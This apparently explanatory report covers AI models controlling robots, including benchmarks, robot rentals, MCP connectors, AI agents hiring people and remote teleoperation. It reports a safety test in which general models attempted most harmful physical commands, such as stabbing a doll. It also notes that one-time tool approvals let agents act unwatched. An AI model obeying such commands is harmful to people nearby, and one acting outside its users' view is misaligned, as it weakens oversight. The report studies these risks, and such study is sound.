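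Having the model write a controller also avoids the delay, because the program then runs at full speed without the model. But the model has to get the physics right before the robot moves. In the July tests, these controllers briefly balanced a quadruped but did not get a humanoid off the floor.

Faster computers will narrow the gap, but a factor of 200 is large. In September, after OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-6 Astra, someone tried using it to control a walking quadruped directly at 50 commands a second. The run lasted five seconds because the model could not keep up, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese report on the early experiments with Astra.

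### What has changed since July

Models have become much better at moving robot arms. In July the best success rate for direct control was 5.5%. The first sign of improvement came from Robocurve, a two-person startup that tests AI models on real robots with its own open-source software. According to *Robocurve*, a profile by the startup's investor, Y Combinator, the startup found that Claude Fable 5 could do simple tasks with a pair of tabletop arms and sometimes beat MolmoAct2, a leading open-source VLA.

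OpenAI released Astra on September 3. 机器之心 reports that in Robocurve's tests, it put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The puzzle is harder because the piece has to line up almost exactly and the arm has to respond to how the edge feels, while a block can land anywhere in the bowl.

OpenAI's Astra model can operate a robot without special training for robotics. It specifies the positions that the gripper should move to, whereas earlier general models mostly gave high-level instructions to a separate robotics model (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). It briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, ahead of models built for robotics. An OpenAI employee also had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, and the fifth attempt was a good likeness.

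With Astra and an arm, steering a pretrained policy is not always the best method, although it looked best by a wide margin in the July tests. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) compared three methods on a real two-armed robot at the data company Toloka, with 20 fixed scenes per test. The robot had to put one object into one container in the easier test, and pick the right object out of three and the right container out of two in the harder one.

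When Astra wrote a conventional control program, the robot succeeded in 60% of the easier scenes and 30% of the harder ones. The program failed on shapes that nobody had planned for, such as clamps. When Astra looked through the cameras and chose the movements itself, success in the harder scenes rose to 90%. This method lets the model correct itself as it goes, but it takes time and costs about $5 per attempt. The worst method was to have Astra pick from a list of ready-made motions by their text descriptions, which worked in 25% of the easier scenes.

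High-level commands therefore help only if they suit the job. A walking policy helps because the model is far too slow to control walking itself, but a short list of fixed arm motions gives Astra less control than it could have used well.

Tests on a wider range of tasks show where general models still fall behind. In October, four of them competed on RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark described in 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28% and Astra 75.99%. The general models beat specialized policies at following instructions and spatial understanding, but all four lost to a specialized policy called Paimon on general manipulation, which included opening doors and pouring. One model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, and lifted it with both hands only after the researchers added a hint about how to hold it.

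The same report shows that the process is slow. With every aid switched on, an instruction-following task took 32.5 minutes on average. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, the average rose to more than 58 minutes and the success rate fell from 90% to 80%.

Humanoids have improved too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 25, 2026) tested how well models could control a simulated G1 in ten household and light industrial tasks. For each task, a model had five practice runs and then ten scored runs in new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written during practice. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. In every navigation run, every model walked the robot to its goal without moving a package. GPT-6.2 Astra also played every melody correctly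 on a toy piano and fitted every part onto a cart on a conveyor.

The models did much worse at housework. Across 90 runs of the dishwasher task, they got only five dishes into the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. The perfect navigation score records whether the robot reached the goal. That is a different skill from lifting a collapsed humanoid by commanding its joints, so the score does not overturn the July result on standing up.

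Playground, a company that sells robot evaluations, combines several benchmarks into one index. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks general language models first and second, ahead of every dedicated robotics model. It also reports that the leading system's relative capability rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous twelve. The index is based on the odds of beating an older robotics model, so a ninefold rise doesn't mean nine times as many finished tasks. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in those three months. That is still fast, but most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

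Flying is harder for the models than moving a tabletop arm. In Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, models wrote software for a small indoor drone that had to find and follow a particular person in an office. Andon Labs split this into five subtasks and set the passing level at what its staff had achieved with AI help. Claude Fable 5 passed four subtasks in its best runs and three on average. It followed the person more closely than the reference software did. But its 3D model of the office was inaccurate, and it flew the real drone toward a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

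Companies have begun to offer these abilities to customers. Waddle Labs, a startup, has an API that connects to robot arms and takes requests in plain language. Its agents split a goal into steps, write the control code, use VLAs where needed and check the outcome. According to a company profile by Extruct AI, setting up a working policy takes about 20 minutes, though this figure doesn't measure how often the policy succeeds.

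As models get better at controlling robots, it matters more whether they refuse harmful instructions. Robocurve tested this in September on a real two-armed robot, with five instructions that included stabbing a baby doll and putting a can of compressed air on a stove. 爱范儿's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026) reports that Astra attempted the harmful act in 97% of its 100 trials and that 62% of these attempts succeeded. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 20% of the time and completed 34%. MolmoAct2 never refused but completed only 6%.

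MolmoAct2's low figure came from clumsiness, so it would rise if the model became more skilled. The test measured whether models obeyed a person's instructions and included no case of a model choosing harm for its own reasons. It shows that an operator could not count on either general model to refuse a dangerous command. The models' makers can train them to refuse more often, but a robot that must be safe around people needs limits that don't depend on the model's judgment.

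### Could every connected robot become a tool?

In September 2026 the MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola argued in *Robot-Use Agents* that these developments could change how robots become intelligent. Today a manufacturer usually has to build a model for each type of robot and run it on the machine, which takes years of engineering. A language model in the cloud isn't tied to one body and already has the data centers and software it needs. If it can operate a robot the way it operates a web browser, Isola writes, "every robot with an internet connection becomes a potential tool". The robots would not need new motors, sensors or chips.

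Isola accepts that robots controlled by a language model still perform far worse than dedicated systems. He also grants that the models respond slowly, that internet connections add delay, and that proven systems may be more reliable where safety is at stake. He suspects that engineers will overcome these limits. Even if they only partly succeed, he argues, millions of existing machines could gain new uses within months, because the improvement would happen in the cloud.

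Isola notes in a footnote that the argument holds only if the robot's software gives the model access to its sensors and actuators. Many robots would need an update for that. Cloud services for robot vacuums and warehouse fleet managers, for example, usually pass on tasks or routes and offer no direct control of the motors. Isola expects that users would normally have to approve the connection, and he warns that hackers could also exploit it.

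A robot's hardware also limits what a model can do with it. Even a much better model couldn't open a drawer with a robot vacuum. Better models would help most with robots that have arms and hands, which are far less common.

Roboticists disagree about whether cloud models will replace the specialized ones. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that a single large model might become good at both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton thought Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes to handle every task. Astra is also far too large to run on a robot, so a robot that depended on it would need a smaller onboard model for when the connection fails.

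The first VLA had the same trade-off between size and speed. In 2023, researchers at Google took a language model that could interpret images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The largest version was the most capable, but it needed four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second. That was already several times faster than the general models in the July tests, but still too slow for many tasks that need quick movements.

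The specialized models are fast but still unreliable. On a deliberately difficult household benchmark, MolmoAct2 succeeded 20.6% of the time and π0.5, a well-known model from the company Physical Intelligence, 10.3%, according to Ai2, the research institute that built MolmoAct2. Specialized models also need training data from a setup like the one they will work in, whereas a general model can often attempt a new task on a new arm from a written instruction.

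Robots seem more likely to combine a small onboard policy with a large cloud model than to rely on either alone. The onboard policy can keep the robot upright and react to contact, while the cloud model chooses the goal and looks at the scene every few seconds. Human teleoperators, who step in when a robot gets stuck, already divide the work with the robot in a similar way.

An AI agent needs little of this skill to use the most common fleets, because vacuums and warehouse carriers handle their own movement once they have a task. Sending one request also costs far less than controlling a robot continuously. At Toropov's price of about $5 per attempt, guiding each of a thousand arms through one short task would cost about $5,000. Better robotics skills matter most for quadrupeds, arms and humanoids, because an agent would have to look, decide and correct itself throughout the job.

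## Can an AI agent rent a robot or reach one through an API?

An AI agent can start a robot vacuum or steer a robot dog today if the owner has connected the agent to the robot's software. Renting a robot is harder because, although rentals have become cheap, especially in China, they mostly come with staff who deliver, set up and operate the machine. No published account describes an AI agent that found a robot, rented it and put it to work without human help.

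### What robot time costs

The most visible market is event rental in China, which took off after Unitree's humanoids performed on the Spring Festival television gala in early 2025. A humanoid then rented for around 10,000 yuan a day. The price fell to between 2,000 and 3,000 yuan by early 2026 and below 1,000 yuan (about $150) by October, according to IT之家's *消息称人形机器人租赁价格大跳水，日租金跌破千元* (2026). One online listing offered Unitree humanoids from 289 yuan a day. Robot dogs cost less than 500 yuan, as 钛媒体 reports in *机器人行业卸下租赁“缓冲垫”* (2026).

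The best-known platform is Qingtian Rent, also called BotShare, which the robot maker AgiBot launched in December 2025. Customers book through a mini-program in the messaging app WeChat, and the most expensive packages cost 100,000 yuan a day, according to TMTPost's *Chinese Robotics Startup AgiBot Launches Robot Rental Platform* (2025). Yicai Global's *China’s AgiBot Launches Robot Leasing Platform With Daily Rates Up to USD14,227* reports that the platform started with over 1,000 robots and more than 600 service providers in 50 cities.

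Three weeks after its launch, Qingtian Rent had more than 200,000 registered users and a little over 200 orders a day, according to the Shanghai government's *World's first robot leasing platform secures seed funding* (2026). That is about 4,200 orders over the three weeks, so even if each came from a different user, only about 2% had rented anything.

Most customers rent robots as attractions. 钛媒体 reports that entertainment made up about 34% of Qingtian Rent's business in the first quarter of 2026 and commercial sales about 31%. People hire a humanoid to draw a crowd to a shop opening or liven up a company party, take photos, and seldom book again. Ai Lin, who rents out humanoids in Hangzhou, told CNN that the robots "still can't operate on their own" and called them oversized toys. ChinaTechNews republished the CNN report as *Chinese robots have captivated the world* (2026).

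Forecasts for this market deserve some suspicion. The research firm iiMedia expects Chinese robot rentals to grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 billion in 2026. At 1,000 yuan a day, 10 billion yuan would pay for 10 million rental days, or roughly 27,000 robots booked every day of the year. Some bookings cost far more than 1,000 yuan, so the number of robots would be lower, but still far above 200 orders a day. In 每经网's *有公司一年七轮融资，机器人租赁火了！* (2026), iiMedia's chief executive, Zhang Yi, describes demand as driven by novelty. Investors are less cautious, and the same article covers Qingtian Rent's seventh funding round of the year. China Daily reports that the online retailer JD has also started renting out humanoids, robot dogs and exoskeletons.

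Household robots can be rented by the month or the hour. Liu (2026) reports in *Renting robots, by the month* that Futuring Robot, a Shanghai company, charges 3,000 yuan (about $446) a month for a household robot that costs more than 20,000 yuan to build. Futuring would need about seven months of rent just to recover the building cost. But it limits customers to a month at a time because it wants each robot to work in many different homes. Its co-founder Louis Shen suggested that some cheap household rentals exist mainly to collect training data.

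Tau Robotics rents out humanoids in San Francisco for $30 an hour to vacuum floors, wipe kitchen counters and take out the trash (Broderick, 2026, *A startup in California is renting out humanoid robots*). In December, the service was still open only to selected applicants. The robots arrive by minivan, usually in pairs, and a person in a central location operates each one with some help from AI (Maxam, 2026, *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*).

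Businesses usually sign longer contracts. Warehouse suppliers may charge monthly per robot or per item picked, and they rarely publish prices because they negotiate each deal. Agility Robotics rents its humanoid Digit by the hour to the logistics company GXO, according to 钛媒体, and a Guangzhou firm, 长林智能, charges factories for the goods its robots make to an acceptable standard and keeps its own staff on site. Hotels can rent from Autobot Rentals, a Norwegian company whose founder told Liu that it maps the building, connects the robots to the elevators and maintains them.

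Remotely accessible laboratories come closest to offering robot time that a program can use directly. Georgia Tech opened the Robotarium in 2017 to let researchers elsewhere run experiments on its small wheeled robots for free. A user uploads a program, the lab's software tests it in simulation, and the robots then run it alongside code that prevents collisions. Commercial "cloud laboratories" offer something similar for chemistry and biology. In 2023, chemists at Carnegie Mellon University showed that Coscientist, an AI system built on OpenAI's GPT-4, could write working instructions for a cloud laboratory and for a robot that handles liquids. The researchers had arranged the access, and people still moved sample plates between machines. These robots also stay in the lab, so an agent can use them only for work the lab is equipped to do.

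### An ordinary rental, step by step

The table lists the steps in a typical rental of a humanoid or robot dog and shows which steps require a person or a legal identity. Details vary between companies.

| Step | What the rental requires | What agent software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Comparing models, dates and prices | Do all of it with a browser or an API |
| Account | A registered person or company | Use an account that its user has opened |
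| Identity check | Proof of who will answer for the machine | Nothing in its own name, since it has no legal identity |
| Payment | A card, bank account or digital wallet, and sometimes a deposit | Pay within limits that its user has set |
| Contract | A person or company that accepts the terms and is liable for damage | Fill in the forms and, where the law and the company allow it, accept on its user's behalf |
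| Delivery | Someone to bring the robot and someone to let it in | Arrange a time |
| Supervision | An operator, on site or remote | Steer some robots in tests; no rental company is known to accept an agent as the operator |
| Return | Someone to pack up and inspect the robot | Arrange a time |

The early steps of renting a robot are ordinary online shopping, and agents can already do much of it. Payment used to be difficult because a merchant can't easily tell whether an agent has permission to spend its user's money. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, addresses this with "mandates", digitally signed records of what a user has authorized. A user who won't be there to approve the purchase can sign a mandate in advance that states what the agent may buy and at what price. Some other services let an agent pay in cryptocurrency from a wallet. In both cases, a person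 or company has to supply the money and the permission at the start.

The need for an identifiable customer is a firmer limit. A humanoid is expensive (Ai Lin paid $30,000 for his first), and the owner wants to know whom to pursue if it comes back broken or injures somebody. An agent can fill in a form with its user's details, but the user remains the customer. Deposits and insurance also address these risks. One vendor asked for a 500 yuan deposit on a Unitree G1, according to Flanders-China's *Humanoid robot rentals gaining popularity in China*, an undated article that lists much higher daily prices than today's. Qingtian Rent offers insurance and, if needed, trained operators, according to City News Service's *BotShare debuts as China's robot rental market eyes 10b yuan milestone*.

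The later steps need people on site, and the price includes their wages. 钛媒体 reports that a small rental operator in Shanghai estimated that a 1,000-yuan booking left about 300 yuan after labor, transport, depreciation and insurance. Cheaper robots won't remove the labor and transport costs.

At its partner conference in September 2026, Qingtian Rent presented a plan to let customers call on robots much as they call on cloud computing. A customer would describe a job, the platform would choose the robots, and the customer would pay per unit of finished work, which the company calls "Workens". An agent could presumably place such an order as easily as a person could. But Zhang Xiuzheng, an AgiBot partner and Qingtian Rent director, said at the event that only toy robots work out of the box, according to 凤凰网科技's *像调用云服务一样调用机器人，擎天租的野心不止是租赁* (2026). Zhang said all others need further development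 and integration at the site, or even remote control. The three-year plan includes 300 city operations centers and 3,000 authorized local centers, so the company evidently expects to need a lot of people.

There is therefore no rental market today that an agent could use unaided. A cooperative user can sign the contract, receive the robot and connect it to a computer for the agent, or connect a robot they already own.

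### What robot makers let a program do

Some robot makers publish a software development kit (SDK), a package of code and instructions that outside programmers can use to write programs that control the robots. Some of these makers also offer a cloud API, which takes commands over the internet. SDKs for walking robots commonly work over a local connection, so a distant agent needs a computer near the robot to relay its commands.

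The SDK for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, is one of the most complete. A program can use it to set Spot's walking speed, send it along a recorded route, fetch camera images and, if the robot has an arm, move the arm and gripper. Only one program at a time can control the body, through a permission that Boston Dynamics calls a lease. Customers need a special license to control the joints directly.

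Programs can use the built-in gait on Unitree's research models or control the joint motors directly, which makes these robots popular for experiments like the ones in *Claude plays robotics*. But Unitree also sells cheaper versions of the same robots without official support for outside programming, so a buyer, or an agent choosing a robot for one, would have to check the exact version as well as the model name.

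Vacuum makers give outside programs much less control. Matter, a smart-home standard that many device makers use, lets a program start or pause a vacuum, choose a cleaning mode and read the robot's status. Newer versions also let it select rooms. Matter has no vacuum commands for setting wheel speeds or viewing the camera feed. Makers may offer more or less through their own cloud services, and many have no public API.

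There are practical reasons for these limits. A maker that exposes joint control takes on the risk that a customer's program will break the robot or hurt someone, and a camera feed raises privacy problems.

Robot brands also have incompatible interfaces, which analysts cited by Yicai Global list among the rental market's problems. This is less of a problem for an AI agent that can write the code itself, as in *Project Fetch*, than for a human programmer, who has to learn each brand's SDK.

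### How a robot becomes a tool for a language model

Even that work is unnecessary if somebody has already written a connector. The most common kind uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for linking AI models to outside software.

An MCP server is a small program that sits between the model's app and the robot's API. When the app connects, the server sends it a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it needs. One tool might be called "start cleaning" and take a room as its input. The app passes the list to the model. If the user asks for a clean kitchen, the model replies with a request to use that tool with "kitchen" as the input. The app forwards the request to the server, which translates it into the robot's own command, so the model doesn't need the details of the robot's API. The result goes back to the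 model as text.

MCP servers, which let AI models use outside software and devices, already exist for both cheap and expensive robots. The Chinese vacuum maker Ecovacs has published one that can start and stop cleaning and send a robot to its dock. Home Assistant, a free program that many hobbyists use to automate their homes, has one that lets a model control the devices the user has exposed. Volunteers have also written one for the Robot Operating System (ROS), free software that runs on many research robots.

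The Ecovacs connector limits a model to a short list of fixed commands. The ROS connector lets a model look up a robot's message channels and publish to them, so the model can send any message the robot's software accepts on those channels. That is convenient in a laboratory, but in a home or warehouse the owner would want to restrict the model's access before using the connector.

A connector lowers the skill needed to control a robot. An owner who can't program a robot dog can install a connector and type a request. The connector can't add abilities that the API behind it lacks, and it doesn't make the model any faster. Many apps ask the user to approve each tool call, but some let the user approve a tool once for all later calls, so the agent can then send commands while nobody is watching.

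### Agents that hire people

Agents have also tried to get physical work done by paying humans, though workers have completed far fewer jobs than the publicity suggests. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, invites AI agents to hire people for errands such as collecting a package or photographing a storefront. It offers agents an API and an MCP server. An agent can search for people, book one and pay from a digital wallet, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. The site holds the money in escrow until the customer approves proof of the work, according to RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*.

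The site reported 539,000 workers within two weeks and more than 776,000 by July, when JURIST published *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). In December it advertised over 787,000 profiles. These are the company's own figures, and they count everyone who offered to work, whether or not anyone hired them.

The best count of actual work comes from Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, who downloaded all 303 job postings publicly visible on February 20. Of these, 99 had arrived through the API or the MCP server and 204 through the website. Posters had marked 37 jobs as completed, but only two of those had a worker recorded.

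The 99 postings don't prove that agents were hiring, because a person can use an API key or tell an agent exactly what to post. Mehta and Deshkumar saw signs of automation in the timing and wording of the posts but couldn't rule out human operators. Workers had submitted 50,953 applications for the 12,049 places advertised, but posters had filled only about 295.

The German newspaper *Die Zeit* reached an even harsher conclusion about RentAHuman, according to Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells AI tools. Researcher Christopher Helm analyzed the platform's data in February and found that every profile had zero bookings and that more than 400,000 of about 500,000 profiles were duplicates. *Die Zeit* also spoke to three people who had said that an AI agent called Memeothy hired them. All three had contacted the bot themselves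 and dealt with it on X rather than on RentAHuman.

RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, gave Business Insider a higher figure of about 1,000 completed tasks, but said the site had no tools for tracking them accurately, as HCAMag reports in *AI's latest side hustle*. The two analyses of the platform's data are therefore better evidence, at least for February. Liteplo also claims that revenue reached $20,000 a month within two weeks of launch, but the site could earn money without anyone finishing a task, because some workers were paying $10 a month for verification.

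Reece Rogers, a reporter at WIRED, offered to work for AI agents for $5 an hour. No bots contacted him, so he began applying for jobs. An agent named Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic on behalf of an AI startup, and when he hesitated, it sent ten messages in 24 hours. He earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. The delivery was marketing for a company, which is consistent with JURIST's observation that an agent on the site usually works for a company or developer.

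In an earlier and better documented case, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office in 2025. The model could ask Andon Labs staff to restock the shelves for an hourly fee, and they did. The model therefore arranged paid physical work, but the experimenters had chosen the workers and set up the process in advance.

RentAHuman may have improved since February. In *RentAHuman*, a profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, the company now describes live projects that include collecting data for robotics firms and an "AI-managed laundromat". Neither that profile nor RentAHuman's December home page gives the number of completed jobs. Some agents may well be hiring people successfully through it, but there is no public evidence of how many, or of how much human help they needed.

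## Who drives robots remotely, and could an AI model do that job?

Most people who drive robots remotely work for the robot's maker or for a contractor. They help robots that get stuck, do chores that the robots can't yet do alone, or repeat movements so that a neural network can learn them. An AI model could already do the job when the operator only has to pick a destination or an object. General models are still too slow to move a robot's arms continuously, as some operators do, but specialized models are learning to do this from recordings of the operators.

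### Headsets, matching arms and single choices

In teleoperation, someone controls a robot from a distance, either continuously or only when the robot needs help. The robot sends back video, readings such as joint angles, and usually sound. The operator watches and moves a control device, and software turns that movement into commands. The operator then sees the result and corrects the next movement. A delay anywhere in this loop means the operator is reacting to a scene that has already changed.

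An operator wearing a headset sees through the robot's cameras and usually holds a tracked controller in each hand. Software tracks the operator's hands and calculates the joint angles that put the robot's hands in matching positions. *ExtremControl* (2026) describes such a system for the Unitree G1 humanoid. The operator first stands in a neutral pose so the software can adjust for differences in height and arm length. The software then tracks only the hands, feet, torso and pelvis, and a trained policy determines the joint movements.

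A headset seems to work better than a flat screen for driving a robot remotely. In *PUPPET* (2026), 30 people did the same task with a TIAGo robot, a wheeled machine with an arm. It took them about 69 seconds with a headset, 95 seconds with a flat screen and 72 seconds in person. The flat-screen times were still falling in the last trials, so practice might close some of the gap.

In matching-arm control, the operator moves a "leader" arm, and the robot's own arm, the "follower", bends its joints in the same way. *Improving Low-Cost Teleoperation* (2025) explains that this is easier when the leader is built like the follower, because the software can match the two joint by joint. The leader can be cheap. GELLO, a popular design, uses hobby servos, according to *TacGELLO* (2026), but it gives the operator no sense of touch.

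That matters when the robot has to press on something. In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026), people using GELLO or a headset often triggered emergency stops in tasks such as grasping a spoon, because the robot hit things too hard. The paper's system let operators feel the contact and moved the leader arms back on course when it detected an attempt going wrong. It succeeded at least 98% of the time, against about 80% for the other methods.

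In the least hands-on form of teleoperation, the operator picks a route or an object to grasp and the robot's software does the rest. Kiwibot, a food delivery company, worked this way in Berkeley, California. The San Francisco Chronicle reported in 2019 that workers in Colombia sent each robot a new waypoint every five to ten seconds.

### How much delay an operator can tolerate

People steering a simulated robot with a joystick first became significantly slower and less accurate when their commands arrived between 200 and 300 milliseconds late, according to *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Ten volunteers in their twenties steered the robot along a route with delays of up to 500 milliseconds. Brain recordings showed extra mental effort at shorter delays, starting between 100 and 200 milliseconds. The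 sample is small, but the result is plausible for a task that needs constant correction.

Delay also impairs software that drives remotely. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) describes 180 simulated drives in which an automatic controller used delayed video to steer a vehicle. The controller reliably kept the vehicle in its lane when the video was up to 150 milliseconds late, and usually failed when the delay exceeded 225 milliseconds. A faster or more skilled controller might do better, but an AI model in a distant data center would still receive delayed video.

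With humanoids, much of the delay comes from the robot itself. *ExtremControl* used published videos of ten earlier systems to estimate the delay between the operator's movement and the robot's, which ranged from 178 to more than 700 milliseconds. The paper attributes the delay to a common type of joint controller that receives a target position but no target speed. This controller resists all movement, including the movement it is supposed to make, so the joint lags behind its target.

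For slow movements, the lag is roughly 2(1 − η)/ω, where ω is the joint's natural frequency and η is the fraction of the target's speed that the controller takes into account. Stiffer joints have a higher natural frequency, so they lag less. If ω is 20 radians per second, the lag is 100 milliseconds when η is 0 and 30 milliseconds when η is 0.7. *ExtremControl* added the speed term and simplified other steps, which cut the total delay to 54 milliseconds with wired body tracking and 64 with a wireless headset. *Teleopit* (2026), another humanoid system, responded in about 50 to 150 milliseconds over Wi-Fi.

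How much this helps depends on the job. As the delay rose in the *ExtremControl* tests, the robot went from returning 80% of ping-pong balls to 20%. Stacking cubes, which is closer to most housework, only got slower, from 7.6 to 10.1 seconds.

Arms that follow a person's hand can also cope with a longer delay if nothing else in the scene is moving. *Bilateral Teleoperation with Compliant 6-DOF Pose-and-Force Sensing* (2026) measured a combined network and controller delay of about 185 milliseconds on a good network, and concluded that everyday handling would still be possible on a worse one. In *Human-Robot Interface for Teleoperated Robotized Planetary Sample Collection and Assembly* (2024), operators with a force-feedback device did as well with a one-second round-trip delay as with none. At two seconds, their success rate at fitting a sample into a slot fell from 90% to 65% because they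 felt the contact too late.

Medical tests support the same conclusion. In *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026), operators steered a guidewire, the thin wire that doctors thread through blood vessels, with commands delayed by up to 392 milliseconds and video by up to 522. They reached the target in 53 of 54 attempts, and a robot malfunction caused the only failure.

Few studies measure how delay affects operators who only choose a route or a grasp. The closest is *Visual-Haptic Model Mediated Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound* (2025), in which 15 people worked with a local model of what the distant robot was touching. A delay of 500 milliseconds made no significant difference to their speed or effort. An operator who only makes choices should tolerate longer delays, because each choice adds the delay only once. If a delivery needs five choices, a one-second delay adds five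 seconds to the trip.

When messages are lost, the robot may carry on with an old command. *TEAR* (2026) found in simulated tests that moderate losses did little harm but severe losses made more attempts fail. Its remedy is to keep a vision-language-action model on the robot and switch control to it when the connection gets bad.

These limits allow operators to work from another continent. Light takes about 50 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometers through optical fiber, although signals take longer over real internet routes. In *From Canada to Japan* (2025), people in Canada drove a robot in Japan and reported no significant difference from driving one nearby. Most participants were students, and the task was simple. A harder task might have exposed a difference.

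### NEO and its remote helpers

The best-known plan to have people remotely operate robots in homes comes from 1X, which makes a soft-bodied humanoid called NEO. In *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the company opened orders at $20,000, or $499 a month with later delivery, and promised the first deliveries for 2026. Owners give NEO a list of chores. If it hasn't learned to do one, they can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it.

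In early November 2026, Koetsier (2026) still described NEO as "upcoming" in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, though 1X's chief executive had promised that it would reach homes this year. Some employees were already using a detached NEO head to control their televisions. The remote service is therefore largely untested in customers' homes. Tau Robotics, the San Francisco company that rents out humanoids by the hour, is ahead of 1X because its operators already clean for selected applicants.

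Most of what outsiders know about NEO's remote help comes from a test by The Wall Street Journal in October 2025. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) recounts that a voice told the reporter, "I am a remote operator in a different room in the building". Even with a person in control, NEO took five minutes to put three glasses and some dishes into a dishwasher and two minutes to fold a sweater, according to DroneXL (2025). Human control is evidently not enough to make the robot fast, because its hands and controls also slow it down, and they would slow down an AI model that used them too.

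1X and its reviewers disagree about how much the operators will do. The company says on its website that NEO works autonomously by default. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that NEO probably can't do any task longer than about 30 seconds on its own. Bernt Børnich, the chief executive, said at the launch that teleoperators would do much of the work at first, but he hoped to ship a mostly autonomous robot in 2026.

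Robot makers' videos often don't make clear whether a robot is acting autonomously. Token Runner checked ten recent videos from six robot makers, and only three, all from the American company Figure, stated that the robot was autonomous. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026), citing WIRED, reports that engineers had preprogrammed or remotely controlled some of the movements in a July demonstration of NEO's new hands.

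### Who the operators are and what they earn

Few companies publish figures about their operators, and the most detailed figures are at least a year old. In 2025, Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, visited an office in Manila where staff monitored robots that restock drinks in Japanese convenience stores. The robots, built by the Tokyo company Telexistence, mostly work on their own. When one drops a can, an operator puts on a headset and uses the robot to pick it up.

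Companies pay other operators to produce training data. In 2024 Tesla advertised for people to walk for more than seven hours a day in a motion-capture suit and headset, so that its Optimus humanoid could learn from their movements. AgiBot runs a site in Shanghai where operators guide dozens of humanoids through jobs such as folding shirts. Reuters reported in 2025 that the site was open 17 hours a day.

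| Work | Operators | Pay | Robots per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding NEO through chores, from California | Not published | Not published | One at a time |
| Helping shop robots in Japan, from Manila (2025) | About 60 | $250 to $315 a month | About 50 watched, one controlled at a time |
| Guiding Kiwibot's delivery robots, from Colombia (2019) | Not published | Under $2 an hour | Up to three |
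| Recording movements for Tesla, in the US (2024) | Not published | $25.25 to $48 an hour | None, since the operator wears the sensors |

The number of robots one person can handle depends mostly on how often the robots need help. A person who guides every movement can handle only one robot. If each robot needs just one minute of help per hour, one person could handle at most 60, and fewer in practice because some requests would overlap.

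Low wages also weaken the business case for replacing operators with a large AI model. At 160 hours a month, the best-paid operator in Manila earned about $2 an hour. Toropov paid about $5 for each attempt by GPT-6 Astra, enough to pay that operator for two and a half hours. This comparison leaves out office and equipment costs, and model prices tend to fall quickly.

Some people see remote labor as the main product. A commentary in The Robot Report urged 1X to sell NEO as a body for remote workers, with operators controlling fleets of humanoids in homes, hotels and eldercare facilities from miles away. That would create many accounts with live access to other people's rooms.

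### What an operator can see and do in a home

During a session, a NEO operator can see through the robot's cameras, hear through its microphones and move its body. Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that the first buyers have to agree to this in a contract. 1X says it limits the access in several ways:

- Owners choose the time slots in an app and can end a session at any time.
- Owners can keep the robot out of certain rooms.
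- Software can blur people in the video.
- The robot's ears light up while an operator is in control.
- NEO doesn't pick up anything hot, sharp or very heavy, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*.

TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* reports that owners can also opt out of having their data used to improve NEO. But Børnich presents privacy as a trade-off, saying NEO works better for owners who share more.

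These limits cover when the operator may connect, where the robot may go and whom the operator may see, but they do much less to restrict what the robot's hands do inside a permitted room. An operator allowed to tidy a desk can also open an envelope on it. TechRadar quotes a Reddit user who worried that police with a warrant could order an operator to search a wallet while the owner was out. The user was speculating about the law, but NEO's hands are probably capable of searching a wallet.

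It also matters which computer enforces the limits. If the robot blurs the video before sending it, no operator receives the clear picture, but if the operator's software does the blurring, the clear picture has already left the house. 1X's launch announcement doesn't specify which computer enforces the limits, whether the company logs each session, or whether owners can see the record. Without a log, an owner who comes home to an open drawer can't check who opened it.

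1X also advertises a feature that lets NEO's owners pilot the robot "from anywhere in the world" with a phone app and a headset. An owner's account therefore needs as much protection as an employee's.

### When a company replaces its operators with a model

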